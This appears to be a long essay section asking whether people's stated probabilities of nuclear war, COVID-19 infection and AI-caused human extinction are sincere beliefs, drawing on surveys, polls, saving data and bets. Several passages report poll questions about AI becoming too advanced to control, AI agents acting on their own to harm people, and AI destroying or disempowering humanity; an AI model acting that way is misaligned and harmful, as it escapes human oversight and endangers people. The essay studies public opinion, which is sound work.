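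Later support comes mainly from the same group of researchers. Russett et al. (1994), in *Did Americans Expectations of Nuclear-War Reduce Their Savings*, compiled a longer series of survey answers about nuclear war and found that expecting a war lowered American saving in much of the period from 1948 to 1993. Slemrod cites similar results from the economists Patric Hendershott and Joe Peek, who tried several definitions of saving. All of these studies use the same few decades of American history, so they aren't separate tests in the way surveys of different people would be.

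### Could anxiety explain both answers?

A frightening event can make people spend more even if they don't expect to die soon. *Identifying Time Preference Shocks* (Molnar, Rondinelli and Wong, 2026) compares two groups of Italian households at similar distances from the epicenter of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake. One group felt the earthquake but had no damage to their homes, and the other lived where the ground didn't shake. The comparison was possible because the area's geology carried the waves unevenly.

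After the earthquake, the shaken households gave more impatient answers when choosing between money now and more money later. Those with savings also raised their everyday spending by 11 percent relative to the others, or about €175 a month. Molnar and colleagues calculated that fear of an early death could explain the impatience only if a 40-year-old came to expect half as many remaining years, which is hardly plausible. The households did not buy more disaster insurance either. The change was strongest among old people and people in poor health, and the shaken households rated their own health as though they had aged about ten years. Molnar and colleagues conclude that stress was the likely cause.

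Stress could have the same effect on someone who lies awake worrying about missiles. It might lead them both to spend more and to give a high chance of war, without their spending being based on that number. But feeling the ground shake is much more stressful than hearing about missiles on the news, so ordinary worry about war probably has a smaller effect.

The evidence on how people felt about nuclear war is mixed. Fiske (1986) reviewed more than fifty studies in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*. People who were more anxious about nuclear war also tended to be more anxious about death, to have lower self-esteem and to feel unsupported by others. We would expect this if general anxiety affected people's answers about war.

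But the typical person in Fiske's review was not very anxious. People in one local survey put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetime at a third on average, and people in another put it at a half. Most rated their own chances of surviving one as poor. Fiske works out that they were in effect giving themselves about a one-in-three chance of dying in a nuclear attack, yet they seldom worried about it. If their answers mainly reflected worry, people who worried so little should have given lower numbers.

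Preliminary research that Fiske describes also found some people who gave war a high chance but were only moderately worried. Psychologists called these people hedonists because they believed the prospect of war justified enjoying life now. Slemrod's theory describes such people, and it is hard to attribute their answers to fear. Others thought war was quite possible but impossible to prevent, and reported little anxiety.

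Fiske found that most people didn't write letters, sign petitions, join organizations or take other political action about nuclear war either. They may not have believed the probabilities they gave, but most people do little in politics beyond voting, and there was no sign that they expected their efforts to make a difference. Saving is a better test in this respect, because people who expect a war have a reason to spend their savings even if they have no hope of preventing it.

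Lauriola, Di Cicco and Savadori (2024), in *Apocalypse now or later?*, found that Italians' sense of the risk of nuclear war varied with the amount of news coverage and its emotional tone. People could be responding to the amount of coverage because they form beliefs from the news, because it alarms them, or both.

More recent research on war and spending mostly finds the opposite of what Slemrod found. *The Impact of Geopolitical Risk on Consumer Expectations and Spending* (Gorodnichenko, Georgarakos and colleagues, 2025) used a survey of households in eleven euro-area countries. In December 2024 and March 2025, people rated from 0 to 10 how concerned they were about the effect of geopolitical events on their household's finances. When a household's concern rose by one point, its spending fell by 0.7 percent on everyday goods and services and by about 4.5 percent on durable goods. However,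 people were 0.8 percentage points more likely to buy a holiday, compared with an average of 18 percent.

The two findings are compatible because these people were thinking about a war that would make them poorer through higher taxes and prices, which is a reason to save. If they had expected to die, they would have had a reason to take the holiday. Gorodnichenko and colleagues also asked about concern rather than probability, so their survey doesn't test whether people believe the chances of war they state.

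In the European survey, people who became gloomier generally spent less. This somewhat weakens the case against Russett and Slemrod, because gloom about the world then less easily explains why people who expected nuclear war saved less. Anxiety could still account for part of the American result, as the earthquake study suggests, but it would have to be a kind that makes people want to enjoy their money now.

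### Two ways of asking about the same infections

Researchers could compare people's answers about COVID-19 with official counts, whereas nobody can say what the right answer about nuclear war was in 1983. For *Which Beliefs?* (2021), Heffetz and Ishai ran a daily online survey of American adults from March 24 to August 24, 2020, and collected 13,880 usable responses. About a quarter of respondents took part twice. The respondents came from every state, but as a group they were younger, better educated and more liberal than Americans in general.

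Respondents estimated how many people in their state had been infected with COVID-19 so far and how many would have been infected a month later. The difference between the two answers is a forecast of new infections. Respondents could type a number of people or a percentage of the population, and the screen showed both. Later in the survey, they gave the average chance that a person in their state would get infected in the next month.

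These are two ways of asking for the same thing. In a state of 10 million people, an average chance of 1 percent means 100,000 expected infections. Someone who forecasts 30,000 new infections should therefore put the average chance at 0.3 percent.

The forecasts of new infections averaged about half the official numbers, but they generally rose and fell with them over time and from state to state. Estimates of total infections so far were also about half the official figure, and correlated with it at 0.41. This is fairly good for people who were asked not to look anything up.

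The stated chances were on average 79 times as high as those implied by the same people's forecasts of new infections. At that ratio, the person who forecast 30,000 infections would put the average chance at 24 percent, which would mean 2.4 million infections in a month. People who forecast more infections were not much more likely to give a higher chance (the correlation was 0.13).

A belief that official counts missed most infections doesn't explain the gap, because respondents' forecasts were already about actual infections, and their estimates of actual infections were close to their estimates of officially confirmed ones. In 96 percent of responses, the stated chance was higher than the forecast implied, so a few extreme answers didn't cause the gap either. The gap remained large even when the two questions were asked back to back.

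Getting infected in a given month was still rare in 2020, so part of the excess probably has the same cause as the teenagers' high estimates of their chance of dying. The question's format also seems to matter. In early 2021, Heffetz and Ishai surveyed another 1,530 people and made the question about cases look more like the one about chances. The answers about cases then had no relation to official figures, just like the stated chances.

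### Predicting behavior without following the evidence

From June 2020 the survey also asked about nine private precautions, such as washing hands more often, disinfecting groceries and not touching one's face. The number of precautions people took had almost no correlation (0.02) with the forecasts of new infections, which followed the official data. It had a correlation of 0.20 with the stated chances, which did not follow the data.

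The tenth of respondents with the lowest stated chances gave an average risk of 0.2 percent and took an average of 4.0 of the nine precautions. The tenth with the highest stated chances gave an average of 66 percent and took 5.8. Between these two groups, respondents who stated a chance ten times as high took about half a precaution more on average. The relationship was modest, with stated chances explaining only 4 percent of the variation in behavior. But they predicted behavior much better than the forecasts did, including among Democrats and Republicans separately.

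Each forecast was the difference between two estimates, so it contained the errors of both. That may be one reason the forecasts did so badly, but it can't be the main one, because people's estimates of total infections so far, which were single answers, did little better. The relationship between people's stated chances and their precautions was slightly weaker when the questions about precautions came first, so people weren't simply making up a chance to match the precautions they had just reported.

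An unrealistic number can still predict behavior. Two hypothetical neighbors, for example, both read the local news and forecast 30,000 new infections in their state next month. One is frightened, says the average chance of infection is 40 percent, and disinfects the groceries. The other is calm, says 2 percent, and doesn't. Their forecasts are identical, so only their stated chances predict who disinfects the groceries. Yet 40 percent is far too high, as the frightened neighbor would have realized after converting the forecast into a percentage of the state's population.

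A link between stated probabilities and behavior can come from a belief about the danger, but also from fear, a cautious temperament or a habit of disinfecting things that makes the world seem dirtier. To find out whether the probabilities follow the evidence, researchers have to compare the two. Workers' stated chances of losing their jobs predicted both who lost their jobs and whose spouses started working. Stated chances of infection pass only the test of predicting behavior. The swine flu study that offered finer options below 1 percent has the same weakness.

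This result is awkward for both views of stated probabilities. On the belief view, it is hard to tell which answer was the belief. The forecast was far more realistic, but some people may have been repeating a figure from the news that they had never applied to their own lives. The stated chance may be closer to how dangerous the virus seemed to them, and people do act on such impressions. If the stated chance was mostly fear, as the expressive view holds, that fear also made people wash their hands, so it was more than an attitude they wanted to convey to an interviewer.

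Another limitation is that people reported their own precautions. Someone who wants to appear responsible may exaggerate both the danger and how often they wash their hands, which would produce some correlation even if neither answer were true.

### When more danger means less caution

Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues (2022), in *Fatalism, Beliefs, and Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, ran a randomized experiment, like the tariff one, with 3,610 people in the United States and Britain to test whether beliefs change behavior. One group saw an estimate of how infectious the virus was from the high end of experts' range, another saw one from the low end, and a control group saw neither. People had greatly overestimated how infectious and dangerous the virus was, and the expert estimates partly corrected their beliefs.

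The more infectious people believed the virus to be, the less willing they were to take precautions. Akesson and colleagues call this the fatalism effect. It can be sensible for someone who cares only about their own infection, because being careful does little to protect them from a very infectious virus unless they can avoid nearly all contact. For example, cutting risky contacts in a month from ten to five lowers a person's overall chance of infection from 65 to 41 percent if each contact carries a 10 percent chance, but only from 99.9 to 97 percent if each carries a 50 percent chance.

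Heffetz and Ishai found the opposite pattern, even among people who put the chance of infection highest. One study was about how easily the virus spreads and the other about how likely people were to catch it, but both findings could also be true of the same people. If anxious people give higher estimates and take more precautions, an ordinary survey will show that people with higher estimates take more precautions. If researchers raise people's estimates without making them more anxious, some may decide that precautions are pointless.

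The fatalism effect is stronger evidence of belief than the ordinary correlation with hand-washing, because random assignment rules out differences in temperament as the cause. People who took fewer precautions because they thought infection was nearly certain were acting on their beliefs, but a researcher who expected sincere people to be careful would have concluded that they didn't mean their answers. Worry about losing a job to AI could likewise go with either more saving or less.

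## What the public answers about AI extinction

Surveys have asked ordinary people for the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 2 percent in one survey, 15 percent in another and 1 in 30 million in a third. The 2 percent and the 1 in 30 million came from the same group of people.

### Answers in percentages

The Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity from June to October 2022. The participants were experts on those threats and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions (*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*). For comparison, the Institute asked 912 college graduates, largely from Britain and the United States, some of the same questions, according to a post by Bridget Williams and the Institute.

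| Group | Extinction from any cause by 2100 (median, %) | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 (median, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1 | 0.38 |
| College graduates | 5 | 2 |
| Experts | 6 | 3 |

The graduates' answers fell between those of the other two groups. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, recalled wondering whether he could have just asked random people on the internet. But groups can give similar median answers without being equally knowledgeable. When the Institute scored 38 nearer-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, experts and superforecasters both did much better than educated members of the public.

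Rethink Priorities, a think tank, asked 2,407 American adults on June 2 and 3, 2023, how likely it was, as a percentage, that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. It adjusted the results to represent the US adult population. The most common answer was about 1 percent, the median was 15 percent and the mean was 26 percent. About 13 percent said there was no chance.

A newspaper could accurately report that the typical American says 1, 15 or 26 percent. The median is 15 and the mean is 26, so the upper half of respondents must have averaged between 37 and 52 percent. Uninformative answers of 50 may explain part of the high mean. If 15 percent of people gave them, they would add 7.5 points. Rethink Priorities recommends showing the whole distribution, and warns that people who answer in percentages may not fully grasp what their answers imply.

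The median of 15 percent is more than seven times the graduates' 2 percent, although both surveys asked about 2100 and recruited people through the website Prolific. Education may explain part of the gap, and so may timing, because ChatGPT came out between the surveys. The American survey was mainly about a public statement, signed a few days earlier by many AI researchers and executives, that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority. Anyone who read the statement just before giving a number had a reason to choose a higher one.

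### Answers in words

The latest national polls offer phrases instead of percentages. The table also includes an older poll that set time limits.

| Date | Respondents | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 2,444 US adults | 9% thought AI extinction at least moderately likely within 10 years, 22% within 50 years |
| October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity |
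| May–June 2026 | 3,008 US registered voters | 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI |
| September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | 17% thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, 46% saw a large or moderate risk, 15% a small one and 7% none |

The 2025 figure comes from a YouGov poll for Yahoo, described in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The 27 percent comes from a poll for the magazine The Argument, reported in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. The polling company Public First ran the September 2026 poll for the news site Politico. Sputnik's *民調：大多數美國人認為人工智能毀滅人類的風險真實存在* (2026) gives the full set of answers in Chinese, and Express News' *63 فیصد امریکی سمجھتے ہیں کہ اے آئی انسانیت کے ختم کرسکتی ہے* (2026) gives the sample size in Urdu.

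Differences in wording are more likely than changes in opinion to explain most of the swing in the last three rows, where belief in AI extinction appears to halve in about seven months and then more than double by September. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent would not call it likely, but could well call it a moderate or large risk, given what is at stake. Public opinion could therefore have barely changed between the 27 percent and 63 percent results.

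News may also have had some effect. Sputnik notes that two Anthropic employees had just put the chance that AI would destroy humanity within ten years at 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) cited earlier estimates of 10 to 20 percent from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and as high as 20 percent from Elon Musk. If a survey now asked for percentages, some people would probably repeat one of these figures. That could be a sensible way to form a belief about a technical subject, but their answers would add no information to the original estimates.

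Answers also depend on the time limit in the question. Rethink Priorities compared its April 2023 poll with a YouGov poll that set no limit, in which 17 percent called AI extinction very likely and another 27 percent somewhat likely. Together that is twice the share in the Rethink Priorities poll who thought it at least moderately likely within 50 years. When YouGov asked in 2023 about the end of the human race from any cause, 18 percent thought it at least somewhat likely within a decade and 51 percent within a millennium. So people distinguish between short and long periods, at least when one survey asks about both.

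People can also use these phrases to endorse claims that seem to conflict. In the October 2025 poll, 63 percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, but 61 percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, as Android Central reported. The figures add up to 124 percent, so at least 24 percent of people must have said both. Someone could consistently give both answers, because people could lose control of a machine less intelligent than they are, and "somewhat likely" may mean little more than "possible". But the overlap makes it risky to assume that everyone who chose "somewhat likely" believes the chance is above one half.

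Voters who thought extinction likely named AI as a top political issue only slightly more often than other voters did. In Jain's figures, 27 percent of voters thought extinction likely, and 25 percent thought so but did not name AI as one of their two top issues, which leaves about 2 percent who did both. Six percent of all voters named AI. That means roughly 7 percent of those who thought extinction likely named it, compared with 5 or 6 percent of everyone else. This doesn't show that the 27 percent were insincere, because voters may rank issues by what they expect politicians to fix.

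In April 2023, Rethink Priorities also looked for signs that people were hiding their views. It asked them to guess what share of Americans thought AI extinction at least moderately likely within ten years. The average guess was 18 percent and the median 13 percent, while 9 percent said they thought so themselves. A few people may have hidden their view for fear of seeming unhinged, or people may have guessed too high.

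### Answers about worry

Some of the most widely quoted figures measure concern rather than probability. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 38 percent of Americans were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 35 percent were somewhat concerned, 14 percent were not so concerned, and 11 percent were not concerned at all. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported the same month that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

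People can be very concerned about something they think is unlikely, as with workers' worry about losing their jobs to AI, so 73 percent being concerned does not mean that 73 percent think extinction is likely. Quinnipiac's respondents were also more worried about people using AI to do harm (52 percent) than about AI agents acting on their own (33 percent), and some may have had misuse in mind when they answered about human survival.

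Journalists sometimes confuse how large people think a risk is with how much they fear it. Landymore (2026) reported the Politico poll under the title *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, but the poll's figures describe how large people thought the risk was.

Rethink Priorities asked about worry and likelihood separately in April 2023, because "concerned" can mean that something is probable, that it would be terrible, or that it makes one anxious. In their daily lives, 72 percent of people worried little or not at all about AI. Worry was more closely related to whether people expected AI to do more harm than good overall than to whether they expected extinction. This is some evidence against the idea that answers about extinction merely express worry, although the general question may have picked up worries about jobs and much else.

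### The same people answering in odds

The Institute surveyed its college graduates again in a different format. It showed them ten events with known odds, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of each kind of extinction.

| Extinction by 2100 | Median in percentages | Median in odds, after examples | First median divided by second |
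|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

By comparison, when Heffetz and Ishai asked about COVID-19 infections in two ways, the answers differed by a factor of 79. At 2 percent, extinction by AI would be 6,000 times as likely as dying from lightning, while at 1 in 30 million it would be one hundredth as likely.

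The median for AI was two-fifths of the median for all causes when people answered in percentages and half of it when they answered in odds, so the ratio hardly changed. Medians can hide how individuals answered, and people who wrote tiny odds for everything would produce a similar ratio. Still, we would expect this result if people had a rough sense of how AI compares with other dangers but no idea how large any of the numbers should be.

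The follow-up changed at least three things at once, any of which could explain its results. Respondents switched from percentages to odds, saw a list of mostly unfamiliar probabilities, and answered the same question again, which may have made them think their first number was wrong. An experiment that changed one of these at a time could show which mattered most.

The most obvious explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. The medians of 1 in 15 million and 1 in 30 million are not far from the odds of a newborn becoming president. Percentages may also anchor people, since they bring to mind numbers between 1 and 99. If anchoring is the cause, people who see examples of common risks, such as 1 in 6 for a roll of a die, should give much higher answers than people who see examples of rare ones.

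The Institute ran a similar test, removing the rarest examples from the list and asking again. Several people chose the lowest number that remained, so their answers evidently depended on the list. But Karger points out that they may have been trying to say the risk is very low. Pure anchoring doesn't explain why they kept choosing the bottom of the list rather than the middle. Someone who thinks the risk is lower than every example shown would choose the lowest number on any list. They would be reporting a belief, though without a specific probability in mind.

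Alternatively, many people may have no settled belief about AI extinction until they are asked for one in a survey. If so, the same person should give quite different answers on different days, even in the same format, and reminders should change the answers a lot. Rethink Priorities found some evidence of this in Britain in the summer of 2024, when it asked 1,452 adults to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Only 9 percent mentioned AI. In an earlier YouGov poll that offered a list, about 17 percent picked it, even though respondents seem to have chosen about two causes each rather than three. The pattern was reversed for climate change, which 58 percent named unprompted and 38 percent picked from the list. Perhaps AI doesn't occur to people but seems plausible once it is mentioned. Rethink Priorities adds that some may think of it but feel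 silly writing it down.

Percentages may also be too coarse for beliefs about such a small chance, and some people who said 1 or 2 percent may have meant something like 1 in 10 million. If so, the answers of people who said 1 percent should fall a long way, while those of people who said 50 percent should stay near 1 in 2. Answers should also fall if a survey offered finer steps below 1 percent, as the swine flu study did, but showed no examples. The large number of Americans who said about 1 percent in 2023 fits this explanation well.

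That explanation works less well for the people who said 15 percent, since they could have chosen any whole number from 1 to 14. In a story Karger tells, a journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. She said she had to be an optimist, and when the journalist asked whether that meant zero, she answered "Not zero. Maybe like 15%." If an optimist can say 15 percent to mean "low", the median American in 2023 may have meant something similar.

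These explanations can all be partly true, but they have different consequences for the expressive view. Graduates who wanted to voice alarm about AI could still have done so in the odds format by writing 1 in 2, but at least half of them wrote 1 in 30 million or less. Their earlier 2 percent therefore probably didn't express alarm, though we can't conclude the same about people in other surveys who answered 50 or 90 percent. The result also doesn't show that the graduates really believed 1 in 30 million all along, since the examples may have pulled their answers too low, just as percentages may have kept them too high.

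Karger said in 2024 that the result "should give you pause" about the experts and superforecasters too, since the public had given roughly the same numbers as they had. The Institute had not yet tried the odds format on either group. One of its employees, speaking in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in these groups because most of the experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities.

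That seems reasonable, but even a much smaller effect could be very large. The graduates' median for AI fell by a factor of 600,000. If the experts' median fell by a factor of only 1,000, it would drop from 3 percent to about 1 in 33,000. No one has asked the experts to answer in odds, so we don't know how firm their percentages are.

### A Harvard audience before and after a talk

On March 11, 2026, about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions at the end. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey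 both before and after the event.

Respondents estimated the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range.

Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 gave a higher one and 6 a lower one. The mean, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median appears to have jumped 20 points, but it can cross into the next range when only a few people near the boundary change their answers.

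| How much they had heard about the topic before | People | Gave a higher answer (%) | Same (%) | Lower (%) | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60 | 40 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39 | 52 | 10 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22 | 75 | 3 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 80 | 20 | −4 |

Newcomers changed their answers most, as we would expect if the arguments were new to them. People who raised their answers also tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs, but it would fit equally well if newcomers had no settled belief to begin with. The fall among experts is based on two people and may be due to chance.

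The study doesn't show what the public thinks. People who attend a talk with that title are unusually interested in the subject, and 93 percent of this audience agreed before the talk that AI extinction risk should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll.

The two surveys are better evidence about change, because they compare the same people's answers before and after the talk. But no comparison group heard a different talk, and everyone answered the second survey just after listening to a speaker who wanted the number to be high. Anonymity reduced the pressure to please him but didn't remove it. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to leave early, the average change would look too large. No one repeated the survey a month later to see whether the change lasted.

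The format probably raised the answers too. Six of the seven ranges were above 5 percent, so someone who believed the chance was 1 in 30 million had to pick the same range as someone who believed it was 4 percent. Each range also had a label, and the one for 20–40 percent was "possible but unlikely". Someone who thought of the risk in those words, with no number in mind, would have been counted as answering 30 percent.

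The assumption that companies are unimpeded makes the answers hard to compare with those from other surveys. Suppose someone thinks the chance is 70 percent if nobody intervenes and 10 percent if governments do, and thinks governments are 80 percent likely to intervene. Their overall estimate is 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 10 = 22 percent, but their answer to the Harvard question should be 70 percent. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers answered a version without this assumption. Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent. Kestin and Soares list the assumption among the likely reasons for the gap, along with the self-selected audience, the ranges and the progress of AI since 2023.

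## Which tests can be run on answers about AI extinction

Comparing answers with outcomes doesn't work for human extinction. Tests of behavior work only for people who give very high probabilities or expect extinction within a few years. The most promising remaining tests check whether people's answers are consistent with each other and whether they change when the evidence changes.

### Waiting for the outcome

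Extinction would happen to all respondents or to none, so researchers can't measure discrimination. They also can't find any incremental validity, because ordinary respondents have no private information about extinction. Some employees of AI companies may know things the public doesn't, but a national survey would include hardly any of them.

Calibration fails because extinction, unlike inflation, can't provide a series of outcomes. The only outcome anybody will ever observe is survival, and survival says little about most answers. Someone who puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 5 percent gives survival a probability of 0.95. Someone who puts it at 1 in 15 million gives survival a probability of almost 1. Suppose an observer today thinks these two people are equally likely to be right. If humanity is still here in 2100, the observer should give the lower answer a probability of

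1 / (1 + 0.95) = 0.51

which is hardly different from 0.50, after a wait of 74 years. Survival counts more heavily against high answers. If the first person had said 90 percent, the same calculation would give 1 / (1 + 0.10) = 0.91.

Paying respondents for accuracy would distort their answers. Nobody would pay or collect after extinction, and if humanity survives, the usual scoring rule pays less for any answer above 0. The most profitable answer is therefore 0, even for someone who is nearly certain of extinction.

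*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a report on the Forecasting Research Institute's regular surveys of forecasters about AI, describes ways of paying people when there is no outcome to score. One is reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters according to how their answers compare with other participants' answers. This may encourage people to think harder, but it also rewards them for guessing what others will say. A respondent who believes the chance of extinction is 20 percent, but expects everyone else to say 2 percent, could earn more by saying 2 percent.

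### Forecasts that can be scored sooner

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do, pose a similar problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that nobody can directly check forecasters' calibration on AGI. It recommends scoring them on resolvable questions (ones whose answers will become known) about AI milestones six to 24 months away. But the review says that how to extend such methods to questions about the distant future is an open problem.

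Accuracy on short-range questions has not yet shown whose estimate of extinction to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on 38 resolved questions from the 2022 tournament and their estimates of long-term risks. Many of the questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change. Questions like these may not separate skilled forecasters from lucky ones very well. The educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them in roughly the bottom 3 percent.

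Resolvable questions can still show whether people exaggerate the dangers of AI when their answers can eventually be checked. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event before the end of 2050. The median answer was 35 percent among the public, 62 percent among experts and 70 percent among superforecasters (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). If the public had answered mainly to voice alarm, we would expect its median to be higher than the experts', but it was about half as high.

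The public's low answer fits its other forecasts, because it also expects AI to improve more slowly than experts and superforecasters do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of when AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with 80 percent success. The median was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. The public also expected that at the end of 2026, the longest task AI could complete at that success rate would be one that takes a human expert three hours. A model passed that mark on May 8, three days before the survey closed, so the public's forecast was too low. The other two groups had expected only about half an hour more.

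This is modest evidence for the belief view. The public's answers about AI seem consistent with one another, and the error on the three-hour question is one people make when they haven't followed a subject closely. But a question about 50 deaths is much less dramatic than one about the end of humanity, and people may express alarm only when a question is dramatic enough.

Forecasting accuracy also doesn't seem to be related to general optimism or pessimism about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* compared the earlier accuracy of members of the public who had forecasting records with their forecasts about AI, and found correlations from −0.2 to 0.27. More accurate people tended to expect slower progress in areas such as drug discovery and driverless taxis, but more investment in AI.

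### How much a sincere answer should change saving

In theory, people who think everyone may die should save less. To see how much less, we can convert a stated probability p for 2100 into a yearly hazard h. If the danger is the same in each of the 74 years from 2026 to 2100,

h = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/74)

An answer of 5 percent implies a hazard of about 0.07 percent a year, and an answer of 15 percent implies about 0.22 percent.

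An American aged 50 has roughly a 0.4 percent chance of dying within the year, and for adults this risk doubles about every eight years. By their own estimate, a 50-year-old who sincerely gives AI extinction a 15 percent chance therefore faces about the same total risk as an ordinary person of 55, and one who says 5 percent faces about the same risk as a person of 52. Few people rearrange their finances because they have aged from 50 to 52.

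The yearly risk may change over time. Assuming rapid AI progress, the Institute's experts gave a median chance of 1 percent by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100 that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity. That is a risk of about 0.2 percent a year until 2050 and 0.1 percent a year from then until 2100. A risk of this size would still matter little compared with people's other reasons for saving or spending.

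Slemrod's model of saving under the threat of war turns these hazards into expected changes in behavior. The table uses the version in which people respond most strongly. Its last column shows how many people a researcher would need in each group to compare those who give the stated answer with those who see no danger.

| Stated chance by 2100 | Yearly hazard (%) | Chance within 30 years (%) | Fall in saving rate (points) | People needed in each group |
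|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 100,000 |
| 5% | 0.07 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 15,500 |
| 15% | 0.22 | 6.4 | 2.0 | 1,600 |
| 50% | 0.93 | 24.5 | 8.4 | 90 |

The sample sizes come from a standard formula,

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ / d)²

where d is the gap in saving rates between the groups and σ is the standard deviation of saving rates, assumed here to be 20 points. With n people in each group, a study has an 80 percent chance of finding the gap statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

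Real studies would need more people than this. If people strongly prefer to keep their spending steady, their saving falls only about a quarter as much, and the groups have to be sixteen times as big. If only half of the difference between two people's answers reflects a difference in belief, and the rest is rounding and guesswork, the gap in saving halves and the groups have to be another four times as big.

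Suppose a survey compares 1,000 people who put the chance of AI extinction at 5 percent with 1,000 who see no danger, and finds no difference in saving. The margin of error is about 1.75 points either way, so the survey could easily miss a sincere fall of 0.6 points and couldn't show whether people believed their answers. If the first group had said 50 percent instead, the same result would cast considerable doubt on their sincerity, because it would rule out a fall of 8.4 points and probably one of 2.1 points, the figure for people who like steady spending.

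A very large gap would also be suspicious. If people who put the chance of extinction at 5 percent saved five percentage points less than everyone else, that belief would be much too weak to explain the difference. They might instead be poorer, or more anxious in general.

Other beliefs about AI also make the comparison harder. People who expect AI to become powerful enough to kill everyone may also expect it to take their job or make them rich. Chapleau and colleagues found that the share of American workers expecting to save a smaller part of their earnings rose from 11 to 21 percent between 2024 and 2025, probably in part because of high prices. They also found that workers worried about AI were younger and better educated than other workers. A researcher looking for a gap of half a point would have to adjust for all these influences almost perfectly.

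### When people expect the end soon

The same probability of extinction matters far more when it covers only a few years, because the risk per year is higher. A 10 percent chance within ten years is a risk of about 1 percent a year, similar to a 60-year-old American's ordinary risk of dying. A 50 percent chance within five years is a risk of 13 percent a year, about the same as for an 85-year-old American man.

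If a person thinks the danger will have passed after those five years, Slemrod's model implies that they should cut their saving rate by 19 percentage points, or by about 5 if they prefer steady spending. In theory, a researcher could detect the larger change with fewer than twenty people in each group. Such people may not be especially rare. In the April 2023 poll, 9 percent of the Americans interviewed, about 220 people, called AI extinction at least moderately likely within ten years. If they meant something close to an even chance but were saving for retirement like their neighbors, that would be real evidence against taking their answers literally.

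*The economics of faith* (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues, 2016) used money to test a belief of this kind among members of a religious group that expected the world to end on May 21, 2011. The researchers offered them prizes payable before or after that date and varied the amounts. Someone certain that the world would end that day would place no value on money due later, so such choices can reveal how firmly people hold the belief.

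The method would not work on a typical answer about AI. At 4 percent interest, $100 today is worth about $122 in five years. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 15 percent by 2100 should ask for $123, which adds only about 0.2 percentage points to the yearly discount rate. That change would be impossible to detect, because Growiec and Prettner cite a review of experiments in which adults' discount rates averaged about 33 percent a year and the estimates varied enormously. But someone who sees a 50 percent chance of extinction within those five years should ask for $243, and that difference might well be detectable.

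### Should believers bet on doom?

Skeptics often ask people who predict an AI catastrophe why they still pay into a pension. The economists Bryan Caplan and Tyler Cowen have challenged them to back their predictions with money. The reasoning is sensible, since someone who says humanity will almost certainly go extinct but plans for an ordinary old age may not mean it.

An ordinary bet on extinction doesn't work, because the person who bets on it can't collect if they win. Caplan avoided this problem by paying $100 up front to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky agreed to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity still existed in 2030, 13 years later. If he could otherwise have borrowed at 2 percent above inflation, that repayment was worth about $155 at the time of the bet, assuming humanity survived. He should then have accepted only if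 he thought the chance of survival was below 100 / 155, or about 65 percent, which means a chance of extinction by 2030 above about 35 percent.

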